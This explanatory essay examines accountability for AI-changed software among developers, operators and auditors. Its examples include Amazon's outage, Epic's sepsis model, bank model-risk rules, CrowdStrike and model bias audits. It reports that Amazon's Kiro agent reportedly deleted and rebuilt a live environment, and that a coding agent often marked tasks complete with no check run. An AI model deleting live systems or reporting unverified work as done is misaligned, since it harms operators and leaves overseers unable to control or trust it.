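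Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 programmers decided whether to accept code revisions. Labelling the code as AI-written or human-written made no clear difference, but people accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. If that holds in ordinary work, the size of AI's changes may be a bigger risk than reviewers' attitudes to AI. The median AI-authored pull request at He's company was 66 lines long, compared with 41 for the others.

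### What review of the finished code can't show

Code review examines the code an agent wrote. While writing it, the agent may also have run commands, read passwords or deleted files, and the finished code may show no sign of this. For example, an agent rewriting the alarm rule could delete the old test recordings to free up disk space, and a reviewer could read every line of the new rule without finding out.

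Many coding agents ask permission before taking some actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents about how carefully they handle these requests. About half said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. Of that group, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other respondents. This difference could easily be due to chance.

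Among survey respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users may hear about more problems and face more approval requests. Respondents working on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than others did for six of the seven kinds of action in the survey.

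The 61% includes anyone who often approved even one of seven kinds of action without close review, and some of those actions may be harmless in a well-isolated workspace. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21% (reading passwords and other sensitive files) to 36% (using the internet or outside services). The respondents were volunteers, recruited mainly through social media and a paid survey site, and they reported on their own habits. Wu and colleagues screened out nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions as incomplete, duplicate, rushed or otherwise suspect.

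Only 20% of respondents said they log or audit what their agents do. The rest may have no record to go back to if an agent's action causes damage that nobody notices at the time.

An agent's report that it has finished is also weak evidence. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, analysed 45 working sessions with a coding agent, dividing them into episodes that each run from one human request to the next. The agent edited code in 893 episodes. They counted an episode as verified if some check ran after the last edit, such as a test, an attempted build or a run of the changed script. They estimated that 23.4% of these episodes ended with no such check (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%).

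They got this number by sorting the episodes with automatic rules, which marked 25.1% as unverified, and then reading a sample of 30 episodes with each label. The rules were right about 25 of the "unverified" episodes and 29 of the "verified" ones, and the final estimate corrects for those errors. An earlier version of the rules gave 42.1% because it missed many of the informal ways the agent tested its work.

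All 45 sessions came from Khan's own computer and one agent product, so the figure may not hold for other people or tools. It could also be wrong in either direction for Khan's own work. Counting checks that failed makes the agent look better, and leaving out testing that Khan did by hand, outside the agent, makes the work look less well checked than it was.

Khan and K S also found that for 57.8% of the coding tasks the agent marked complete on its to-do lists, no check had run between the edit and the mark. When the agent did check, it mostly ran the program once to see whether it worked. Formal tests made up only 4.5% of the checks. A single successful run gives some evidence that the current change works, but it won't catch later regressions unless somebody saves it as a test.

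### Amazon's outage

In December 2025, customers in part of China lost access for about 13 hours to an Amazon cloud tool for tracking costs. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change the system, and that the agent had decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", not AI. It said someone had misconfigured the access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or by hand.

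These accounts don't really conflict. The agent chose a destructive step, according to the newspaper, and the access controls allowed it. Amazon sells Kiro, so it had a commercial reason to emphasise the access controls, but that doesn't make its explanation wrong. Calling the failure "user error" omits the company's responsibility for limiting what one engineer, or one engineer's agent, can delete. On either account, the failure was an action on a live system, which a reviewer reading code would probably not have caught.

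In March 2026 the same newspaper reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would need a senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes.

In October 2026 Amazon published a memo to its engineers about a revised guideline for their role. The memo, introduced in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), recommends judging engineers by long-term outcomes. Although it maintains that measures such as AI usage and numbers of code changes correlate well with results that matter, it calls them deeply flawed and warns that they can do harm as targets. He's company took nearly the opposite approach, with a number of code changes as its target.

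But according to the memo, outcomes can arrive late and are hard to measure or separate from other trends. An engineer might have moved to another team by the time anyone notices a bad change. Judging people by outcomes will encourage careful checking only if the company can trace a failure to the change that caused it and to whoever approved that change.

### Who answers inside the developer?

"The developer" is an organisation, so the duty to explain a bad change could fall on the engineer who submitted it, the colleague who reviewed it or the firm itself.

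The engineer chose the task, gave the agent its instructions and had the chance to watch it work. Open-source projects often hold the engineer responsible because they have no employees to manage and can only set terms for contributors. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular repositories on GitHub. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required a human to be involved and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

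As of early 2026, the guidance for contributing to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, allows AI-assisted code but makes a human responsible for it. Every contribution needs a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. AI agents may not add this line. A human must add it after reviewing everything the AI wrote, and takes full responsibility for the contribution. The guidance also asks contributors to name the AI tool they used.

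Like the kernel, QEMU, a program that lets one kind of computer run software made for another, requires a person to sign the certificate. The kernel's maintainers trust contributors to sign for AI's work, but in June 2025 QEMU's maintainers adopted a policy of declining any contribution believed to contain AI-generated material. They reasoned that the legal status of such material is too unsettled for anyone to certify it honestly.

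According to Bodkin and colleagues, an OpenAI researcher has written that he barely looks at raw code any more and that researchers are losing the ability to take real ownership of work done by models. An engineer in that position could sign for every change without being able to explain any of them. Bodkin and colleagues propose having engineers explain selected changes to an auditor without help from AI, and pausing any release that depends on a change nobody can explain.

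A reviewer offers a second opinion but often knows less about the change than the person who submitted it. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause a review for 29.3% of the practitioners in *Plausible Is Not Enough* when the change was AI-authored, compared with 14.6% when it was human-authored. Reviewers seem to want someone else to vouch for the work.

A sign-off rule like the one reported at Amazon makes it clear who approved a change, but it doesn't give that person time to read it. Suppose one senior engineer must approve the work of six colleagues, each of whom produces changes at the rate of He's company. At the rate before the target, the engineer would have about six changes to review per working day, which would take about two hours at 20 minutes each. At the April 2026 rate, there would be 13 changes, which would take more than four hours. The engineer would then have to give up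 other work, hold up the team or read faster. If the company rewards output, the engineer will probably read faster, and the last person to approve a change can be blamed when something goes wrong.

**The firm** makes the decisions that engineers and reviewers can't. At He's company, management set the target and the company introduced automatic approval. An engineer can decline to submit a change they don't understand, and a reviewer can refuse to approve one, but neither can hire more reviewers, limit what agents may delete or lower the target.

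The engineer should be able to say what the change does and what evidence there is that it works. The reviewer should be able to say what they examined, but it is only fair to expect this if the company gave them enough time. The company should answer to outsiders for the result, and to its own staff for the conditions they worked under.

In He's study, about a third of changes had no human reviewer by April 2026. The engineers who submitted them could still be asked to explain what they had written or generated. But the company, not the engineers, decided that a second person didn't need to review the changes, so the company should justify that decision.

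## What can an operator check that the developer cannot?

An operator sees the software in use. The hospital knows which ward looks after patients on opioids, how often the finger sensors slip there, and which other programs use the alarm's output. The supplier could learn this only by asking every customer. BSA says operators are best placed to judge whether the actual use matches the intended one, review outputs, hear complaints and spot local conditions that affect performance.

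The operator may also have the last chance to stop a bad update. It can delay the update, try it in one place first, or go back to the old version. But it usually can't read the code, and it may not know that the software has changed.

### A sepsis model that did worse in the hospital

The best-known example of a local check predates today's coding agents. Epic, which supplies medical record software to many American hospitals, also supplies a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital system. The paper measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without. Random guessing would score 0.5 and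 a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the model scored 0.63 at Michigan.

The researchers chose an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range. At that threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%). Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

Epic objected that the study left out the tuning hospitals should do before switching the model on. Moving the alert threshold would have traded missed cases against false alarms, but it couldn't have raised the 0.63, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Retraining the model on local patients might have raised it.

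Later evaluations were also unfavorable. Lyons and colleagues (2023) found that the model's accuracy varied considerably among nine hospitals in a single network, so one hospital's result is a poor guide to another's. Kamran and colleagues (2024), working at Michigan again, asked how much of the model's apparent accuracy came from information recorded after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis, when a warning is of little use. Its score was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

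Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. The three studies tested the earlier version, so a hospital that installed the new version needed new results.

Michigan could run this test because it had records of its patients' outcomes and staff who could analyse them. Epic could have done the same analysis if the hospital had shared the data. The operator's advantage therefore comes partly from holding the records, and a developer with good access to them could match it.

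### Four linked systems

Access to one hospital's records wouldn't help a supplier much if the supplier looked only at its own product. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European think tank on regulation, describes a hypothetical hospital that has linked four AI systems from four suppliers. Each system has passed its own assessment and works acceptably alone. The last column below is inferred from how the systems fit together.

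| System | Task | What it takes from the others | What its supplier might notice after A's update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Estimates the risk of death or major complications before surgery | Nothing | Better accuracy for elderly patients |
| B | Suggests how much anaesthetic to give | A's risk rating | Slightly different doses |
| C | Warns staff when a patient on the ward is deteriorating | A's risk class, which sets how readily C sounds an alert | Fewer alerts |
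| D | Helps to allocate beds and plan discharges | C's estimate of deterioration | Different demand for beds |

The supplier of System A retrains its model on a larger and more recent group of patients, and the model becomes more accurate for the elderly. The update falls within a change control plan, which is approved in advance and sets out which changes the supplier may make and how it must test them. System C may still get worse, even though nobody has changed it.

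For example, suppose the old version of System A overestimated the risk for elderly patients and classed 400 of every 1,000 patients as high-risk. The new version correctly classes only 250 that way. System C uses a tighter alert threshold for high-risk patients, so 150 patients per 1,000 now get the looser one. If 12 of those 150 deteriorate, and C catches 90% of such cases early with the tight threshold but 60% with the loose one, early catches fall from about 11 to about 7. System A's estimates have improved, but C's thresholds date from when A classed more patients as high-risk.

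A's supplier would compare A's predictions with deaths and complications and find an improvement. C's supplier has no new version to test, and if it reran its old tests, they would pass because they use the old risk classes. It might notice that the hospital was getting fewer alerts, but that could mean healthier patients, and hospitals generally welcome fewer alerts. To find the fault, someone has to compare A's old and new scores, C's alerts and the patients' outcomes, and only the hospital has all of these.

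The hospital may still not check the combined effect. The surgical department may approve A's update while the wards manage C, and there may be no list of which systems feed which. CERRE finds it unclear how responsibility for the combined effect should be divided, and notes that the EU's AI Act barely addresses how companies in such a chain should tell each other about modifications. The example is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

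### Local validation

Local validation means testing an update on the operator's own cases before relying on it. For the alarm rule, the hospital could proceed like this:

1. It records its baseline, and lists every other system that reads the alarms. It asks the supplier what changed and which tests the supplier ran.
2. It gathers recordings from its own patients. Some it picks at random, to represent ordinary nights. Others it picks deliberately, and here the opioid ward comes in.
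3. Before seeing any results, it decides what it will accept. For example, it might reject any rule that drops an alert which a nurse judges to have been necessary.
4. It runs the old and new rules on the same recordings, without sending alerts to anyone.
5. Nurses look at the cases where the rules disagree. If the old rule produced 6,000 alerts and the new one keeps 2,500 of them and adds none, the 3,500 lost alerts are the ones to examine, or a sample of them if time is short.
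6. It feeds the new alerts into any connected systems and looks for changes there too.
7. It accepts the update, refuses it, or accepts it with limits, such as keeping the ten-second rule on the opioid ward.

None of this requires the source code. The replay would show the twenty-second dips going unreported however the supplier's agent had written the rule. But it can't show how nurses will behave. The best argument for the new rule is that with fewer false alarms, nurses might respond faster to the alerts that remain, and only use on a real ward could test that.

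The last step can also change the operator's position, since EU law treats an operator that modifies a system heavily enough as its provider.

### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the operator installs the update in one place, watches it for a set period, and extends it only if nothing goes wrong. The hospital might start with one ward and keep the old rule running alongside the new one, so a nurse still hears about anything the new rule drops.

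How much a trial reveals depends on its size and on the ward chosen. Suppose the new rule misses something dangerous once in every 500 patient-nights. A two-week trial on a ward with 20 beds covers 280 patient-nights and has only a 43% chance of including such a miss. For a 95% chance, the trial would have to run for about 75 nights. An orthopaedic ward with few opioid patients might run the new rule for a year without trouble, and the hospital would then confidently install it everywhere, including on wards with many more opioid patients. Staged release catches common, obvious faults very well but is much weaker against rare or quiet ones.

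Rollback means restoring the old version. The hospital needs a working copy of that version and its settings, someone on duty with the authority to switch back, and agreed criteria for when to do it. It should practise, because a first attempt during a night shift is likely to go badly. In the example of the four linked systems, restoring A would make C's thresholds appropriate again, but only if the hospital had not retuned C in the meantime. Staff would also have to look for patients whom the faulty version had already affected.

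Delay is also risky. An operator that holds back a security update for 75 nights leaves a known weakness open all that time, and attackers may learn of it from the update itself. A delay that is right for an alarm rule could be dangerously long for protection against a new virus.

### What bank supervisors ask for

For well over a decade, American banks have been validating models they didn't build. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. In the text published by FDIC (2024), supervisors expected banks "to validate their own use of vendor products", even when the vendor kept its code secret.

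A bank without the code could still vary a model's inputs and see whether the outputs moved sensibly. It could also compare the results with those of another model, and the predictions with what later happened to its own customers. When someone adjusted a model, the guidance called for testing the old and adjusted versions against the same real outcomes. If the adjusted version did no better, it probably needed more work before replacing the original.

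Banks were also to track how often staff overrode a model. Frequent overrides, or overrides that reliably improved the results, suggested that the model needed revision. A hospital could similarly count how often nurses put a patient under closer watch even though the software had raised no alert. Banks were also to plan for a vendor closing down or ending support for its product, and to keep enough knowledge in-house to cope.

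On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the other two agencies, replaced SR 11-7. The new guidance still covers purchased models and describes their validation, by the bank or by outsiders, as an important part of managing risk. The agencies also ask banks to consider the combined risk from models that depend on one another, as the hospital with four linked systems would need to do.

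But the replacement is weaker in tone and narrower in scope. It mostly describes "sound practice", whereas the old text set out what supervisors expected. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) repeats an earlier clarification that small community banks need not validate their models every year.

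The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. Its definition of "model" also excludes fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. If a coding agent rewrites a simple rule that a bank uses to block payments, the guidance covers neither the rule nor the agent. It would still cover a credit-scoring model that its vendor retrains.

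The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. The framework covers generative and agentic AI, including what happens when vendors alter the underlying models and whether a bank can suspend an AI system and reverse its harmful actions, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026). It creates no new requirements. Examiners were already asking banks about vendors, "kill switches" and contingency plans in June, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that by October they were also asking how banks limit, monitor and shut down autonomous agents.

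A bank in late 2026 should be ready to explain how it checks a purchased AI system, but no rule specific to AI models specifies which checks to run. The banking example shows that an operator can test software whose code it has never seen. The guidance describes what banks should do but doesn't report what they found, so we can't tell from it how many bad updates such tests catch.

### CrowdStrike and Delta

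On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, a program that monitors computers for attacks. More than 8 million Windows computers crashed, disrupting airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency phone lines. Delta Air Lines cancelled more than 7,000 flights and put its losses at about $500 million, according to Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026). No AI system is known to have caused the fault, but the case is relevant to what operators can do when the supplier controls the timing of updates.

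Many of CrowdStrike's customers had kept Falcon's main program one or two versions behind the latest release, so that others would encounter any new faults first. But the faulty update was a small file of instructions for detecting threats, and CrowdStrike sent such files to every customer's machines at once, whatever version of the program they had chosen. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then the affected computers were crashing at startup, so most could not download the correction and someone had to repair them by hand. ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* reports that Delta had to reset 40,000 servers manually.

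These customers could not validate or stage the update, and they had to visit the machines to roll it back. The update had the sort of fault that a staged release catches, and CrowdStrike could have found it by installing the file on a few ordinary Windows computers. The company has since introduced staged releases for these files and given customers more control over when they arrive.

Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia, alleging among other things that CrowdStrike changed Delta's computers even though Delta had turned off automatic updates. In May 2025 a state judge allowed most of the case to go ahead, including claims of gross negligence and computer trespass. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish them. The suit was still pending in January 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over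 CrowdStrike outage*.

Airline passengers and shareholders have had less success in holding CrowdStrike to account. In June 2025 a federal judge in Texas dismissed a suit by passengers, ruling that the law deregulating American airlines overrides their claims. Reuters reported in January 2026 that they were appealing. The same judge has dismissed a suit by CrowdStrike's shareholders, who cited former employees who said the company had no test plans and no quality assurance team. The shareholders had to show that CrowdStrike meant to deceive investors, and they failed. The judge didn't decide whether the company's testing was good enough, and said the shareholders could try to amend their complaint.

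If Delta's account is right, it would be unreasonable to blame the airline for installing the update, because Delta had turned off automatic updates and the supplier sent one anyway. Even with automatic updates on, Delta could hardly have inspected a file that crashed the machine moments after it arrived.

Delta had much more control over its recovery than over the crash. An airline can decide how many essential systems depend on one product, whether it can still schedule crews without them, and how quickly staff can repair thousands of machines. CrowdStrike and Microsoft both say Delta turned down their offers of help. If that is true, Delta could be responsible for some of the later cancellations, though not for the crash. iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* reports that the US government has closed its investigation into Delta's handling of the disruption.

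An operator can fairly be held accountable for being unprepared, even if it couldn't have prevented the fault. The Georgia court will decide how much of the $500 million each company should bear, unless they settle.

### When the operator can't check

CrowdStrike's customers knew that something had gone wrong, but an operator may not notice when a supplier replaces the model inside a product, because the name and screen may stay the same and the answers may change only slightly. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports a warning from the law firm Polsinelli that a bank's existing vendors can switch underlying models or add agents under contracts that did not anticipate this. The firm suggests new contract terms covering notice of important changes, audit rights and liability for errors.

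An operator can also look for unannounced changes itself by running a fixed set of test cases with known answers every week and investigating when the answers shift. For the alarm software, the hospital could replay the same fifty recordings each Monday. This would detect many such changes with little effort, but it wouldn't identify their cause or catch changes that affect only cases outside the set. A language model's answers vary anyway, so the operator also has to run each case several times to learn how much variation is normal.

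An operator testing a model from outside can find that it treats certain patients badly only if the operator thinks to test cases like theirs. The code or training data might have revealed the problem directly. Outside testing also can't easily rule out a fault that appears only in rare circumstances.

Checking updates is hardest for small operators. Michigan had researchers who could spend months on one model, whereas a clinic with a part-time computer technician will probably install whatever arrives. Even with expert staff, a clinic might have too few patients to detect a change. Suppose an update reduces the share of dangerous dips that set off an alert from 90% to 80%. A hospital comparing the periods before and after the update would need about 200 dangerous dips in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A clinic that sees 50 a year would need four years of data from each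 period, by which time the supplier would have changed the software again. Replaying both versions on the same recordings requires far fewer dips, because any lost alert shows up directly. About 80 would be enough if the update only ever removes alerts. But the clinic would need to have kept recordings, and the supplier would have to let it run both versions.

A small customer also has little power to demand such terms. A national hospital chain may be able to insist on a month's notice and a copy of the old version, but the clinic can either accept the standard contract or find another supplier, who may offer the same terms.

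### Should regulators focus on operators?

Some people still think that regulators should look mainly to operators. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank quoted by NTIA, argued that operators "make the most important decisions about how their algorithms impact society". There is a good deal of truth in this. The same alarm rule could be harmless on one ward and dangerous on another, and the hospital decides where to use it. A regulator that looked only at the supplier would miss that choice. Operators also deal directly with the people who get hurt, who may never have heard of the supplier.

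The argument is weaker for software that changes after purchase. The hospital chose a version that alerted after ten seconds. If the supplier's agent then changes that rule and the supplier installs the new version overnight, the hospital no longer made the most important decision.

Reed and colleagues also object that putting the whole burden on one party makes it answer for things it doesn't know about or control. The organisation using an AI system may not know its risks because suppliers withhold information for commercial reasons, don't know that they have created a risk, or have each built a part that becomes risky only when combined with the others. The objection is strongest in the first case, where the operator would be held accountable for a risk the supplier chose not to disclose. The third case instead supports making the operator accountable, as with the four linked systems,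 because the parts are combined in the operator's own building.

Making only operators accountable would also weaken suppliers' incentive to test. A supplier could leave testing to its customers, each of whom would have to repeat much the same work with less information. A thousand hospitals might replay recordings to find a fault that one engineer could have found by asking about opioids.

Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user mainly responsible but also hold suppliers accountable for the risks they help create. NTIA also wants both to be accountable, with developers telling operators about intended uses and operators reporting back on what happened. For a software update, this would have to happen before installation. A hospital that had a month's notice, a copy of the old version and the right to refuse the update should have to explain why it didn't try the new rule on the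 opioid ward. If it had none of these, it would be fairer to ask why it bought alarm software on such terms and whether nurses on that ward were still checking patients in person.

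## What can an independent auditor establish, and for how long?

A developer knows how it built the software, and an operator sees what the software does in use. An independent auditor starts without either kind of knowledge and has to ask for access, learn an unfamiliar system and report by a deadline. The software usually keeps changing after the audit ends. But the auditor didn't write the software or choose to buy it, so it has no earlier decision to defend.

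### Testing, process audits and investigations

Suppose the hospital hires a laboratory to test the version of its alarm software now on the wards by replaying recordings through the thirty-second rule. Other experts could repeat the test, and the result has a known margin of error. If the laboratory picked 1,000 dangerous dips at random and the rule caught them all, it could be 95% confident that the rule misses fewer than 0.3% of such dips (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This figure applies only to that version and to patients like those in the recordings. If the laboratory takes six weeks and the supplier releases a new version every two weeks, the software will have changed three times before the hospital reads the report.

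Test results can mislead even when nobody has changed the software. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that the problem grows as evaluators move from a single model to the system around it and then to several systems working together, because each step adds sources of variation.

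The laboratory could instead audit how the supplier approves changes. It would read the procedure, interview staff and check a sample of past changes to see whether someone ran the required tests. If 5% of changes had skipped a required review, a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The finding could remain useful through many releases, because companies change their procedures less often than their software.

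But a good process can approve a bad change. The thirty-second rule could have had every test and signature the procedure required and still missed the dips on the opioid ward. A company may also follow a lax procedure perfectly. At the company He and colleagues studied, management allowed some changes to go through with only an AI review, so an auditor who checked only for compliance would have had nothing to report. A better process audit would plant faults. The auditor could submit twenty changes it knows to be harmful, in a copy of the system, and count how many the supplier approves.

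If a patient came to harm on the opioid ward, the laboratory might be asked to investigate. It would work out which version was running, what the old rule would have done that night and who approved the change. Investigators can often explain a particular failure much better than a tester could have predicted it. But they start from a single failure, so they can't say how common such failures are. They also can't say whether the current version would fail in the same way unless they test the repair. Their work depends on old records and versions, and if the provider has retired the model, nobody can rerun it.

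### How much confidence an audit can give

Two auditors can examine the same company and deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on what they saw. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show this difference. The levels are meant for the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the companies that build them.

At the first level, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information the company gives them, and their conclusions are mostly about one system. Brundage and colleagues describe this as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's own statements and look at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach this level soon.

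AAL-3 and AAL-4 require auditors to take still less on trust. At AAL-4, the highest level, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. Neither level is feasible yet, technically or organisationally. Depending on the level, an auditor might need to examine a model's internals, its training process, the company's allocation of computing power and records of management decisions, and to interview staff.

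Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to benefit from more audits. That makes their modest view of current practice more believable. In January 2026, a customer who read that outsiders had audited an AI company should have assumed that the auditors relied on a good deal of information they hadn't verified.

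Greater confidence in a finding doesn't make it last longer. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as the company adjusts its models and the surrounding software and as people use them differently.

### The same audit a year later

Facchini's exercise with language models as venture investors also shows how well an audit's findings hold over time. Each model read a startup pitch and a profile of the founder, decided whether to invest and named a sum in euros. The pitch stayed the same, but the founder's name varied to signal different genders and origins, and the university was either famous (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or less well known. Each audit ran 216 combinations 25 times, for a total of 5,400 requests. Facchini ran the audits in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, using models from five providers.

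After a year, only OpenAI's gpt-4.1 was still available under its original name. Facchini tested the successors of the others. The table gives results for gpt-4.1 and for DeepSeek's model and its successor.

| What an auditor would have reported | September 2025 | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-4.1: average extra investment for founders from famous universities | About €17,000 | About €13,000 |
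| gpt-4.1: advantage of French over White American founders, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek: extra chance of funding for founders from famous universities | 7 percentage points | 33 percentage points |
| DeepSeek: extra money for such founders, among those funded | About €30,400 | About €9,400 |

The DeepSeek rows show how a change of model can make a fixed measure misleading. When founders who got nothing are counted, the average advantage of a famous university more than doubled, from about €31,400 to about €75,100. An auditor who looked only at the sums given to funded founders would have reported a big improvement, because the new model favoured famous universities mainly by refusing to fund founders from other universities.

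The changes in gpt-4.1 are less certain than the table suggests. Taken together, the nine effects Facchini measured differed between the two years (p = 0.005), but no single effect passed the stricter test that accounts for the study's use of only 36 founder names. A repeat five weeks later found no detectable change, which suggests that the shift over the year was more than ordinary variation.

Results for other models were less steady. Over the same five weeks, the famous-university advantage rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, although the model's name hadn't changed. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 0.34 to 0.17. Facchini attributes that fall to instability, because the advantage had moved about as much within a single September run. With only one repeat per model, the study can't show whether Claude had really changed. An auditor, like an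 operator making weekly checks, therefore needs to run its tests several times at the start.

The direction of the bias was much more stable than its size. Founders from famous universities did better in all sixteen runs that used the original pitch. When Facchini tried six models on six pitches, the advantage held in 33 of the 36 combinations. An auditor's finding that models of this kind favour such founders might therefore remain true after a precise finding, such as that this model gives them €17,000 more, is out of date. Facchini developed this theory after collecting the data from the first two rounds, and it is based on a single task, so researchers still need to test it elsewhere.

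### When should an audit expire?

Under New York City's rules on hiring software, an employer can rely on a bias audit for up to a year. Facchini argues that what has happened to the model matters more than the audit's date, and that the system should be re-audited when the provider announces the model's retirement, redirects requests to another model or changes the technical fingerprint that identifies the system.

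It is difficult to find out when a model has changed. Facchini read the public documents and contracts of the five providers and one hosting company, and found no contract that promised a stable model or advance notice of changes. Some providers state notice periods in their documentation, which they can edit at any time. In the two cases where Facchini could compare policy with practice, Mistral and OpenAI each gave three months' notice of a model's retirement instead of the six months in their policies. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. One person classified the passages with help from a language model, so a second reader might classify some of them differently.

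Even the model's name is an unreliable guide to whether an audit still applies. On 8 October 2026 Google announced in its changelog that requests for one Gemini model would now go to its successor. The old name still works, so a company that hadn't read the changelog could keep citing an audit of a model it no longer used. Facchini wants every response to state which model produced it. This would reveal a replacement, but not necessarily a change in how the provider serves the same model. Claude's results changed while the model name in its responses stayed the same.

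Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They would combine occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, with reviews after major releases or incidents and automatic monitoring of things that change quickly. The laboratory's certificate for the hospital might name the software version, the model and the wards it covers. It would lapse if the supplier edited the alarm rule, anyone replaced the model, the hospital connected another program, or a weekly replay of the same recordings produced different alerts.

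Someone still has to decide which edits invalidate the certificate. If every edit did, the hospital would hardly ever have a valid one. If the supplier decided, it would control when its own audit expired. It seems best for the auditor to write the conditions in advance, for the supplier to report every change and for the hospital to run the replay. Each could then notice if another had missed something.

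### Auditors who stay

Another answer to expiry is to keep the auditor involved. In the older practice of independent verification and validation, an outside team checks software throughout its development. *Evaluating the effectiveness of independent verification and validation* (Arthur, Gröner and colleagues, 1999) describes a NASA-funded experiment on whether this works. Two groups received identical requirements, and each designed, wrote and tested its own software. Only one group had an independent team, which used a method developed for the US Army.

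*Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998), a technical report on what appears to be the same study, says the researchers recorded the faults each group found and removed in every phase. According to Arthur and Nance (2000), in *Verification and Validation Without Independence*, the independent team helped its group find errors a full phase earlier, for example during design instead of coding. Removing them took half the effort, and the finished software worked more correctly. Fixing a mistake early takes less work because a misunderstood requirement that survives design turns into code that someone has to rewrite.

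But there was only one group on each side, so the group with the independent team may simply have been better at its job. Statistical tests on the faults can't rule this out, however many faults there were. James Arthur co-wrote both papers, and in the second he argues strongly for independent checking.

*A practical experience with independent verification and validation* reports a less encouraging result from NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, which compared two medium-sized flight dynamics projects that used independent teams with two similar past projects. The teams neither helped the process nor improved the software. This comparison was small too, and the past projects may have differed in other ways. Together, the studies make it plausible that an outside team can help but don't show how often it does. Arthur and Nance cite an estimate that such a team adds 10% to 18% to development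 costs, some or all of which the project may recover by fixing faults earlier.

Unlike those two studies, Zelkowitz and Rus (2004) followed software through years of changes, using data from both the developer of the Space Shuttle's flight control software and the contractor that independently checked it. They concluded that the checking was valuable over multiple releases. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) had earlier described the constant feedback between the two organisations as the greatest benefit of such work, more than the number of discrepancies found. An outside team that works in parallel with the developer can examine each change as it arrives, so its knowledge stays current when a report would become outdated.

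A team that works so closely with the developer may stop being independent. Arthur and Nance quote a 1998 engineering standard with a useful test of independence. The checkers must not have helped to build the software. They must choose for themselves what to examine, how and when, and must be able to report without restriction or pressure from the developer. Someone other than the developer must control their budget.

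### When one company is developer and operator

An AI company that uses its own models to write code, run experiments or test other models is developer, operator and model provider at once. The hospital could refuse the supplier's update or insist on trying it on one ward first, but inside an AI company, the people who might refuse an update work for the same management as the people who made it. Some of the risks fall on people outside the company, who may not know the system exists. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine how companies use AI internally as well as what they sell. Only an outsider is separate from the decision in these companies, so independent verification depends on what the outsider is allowed to see and report.

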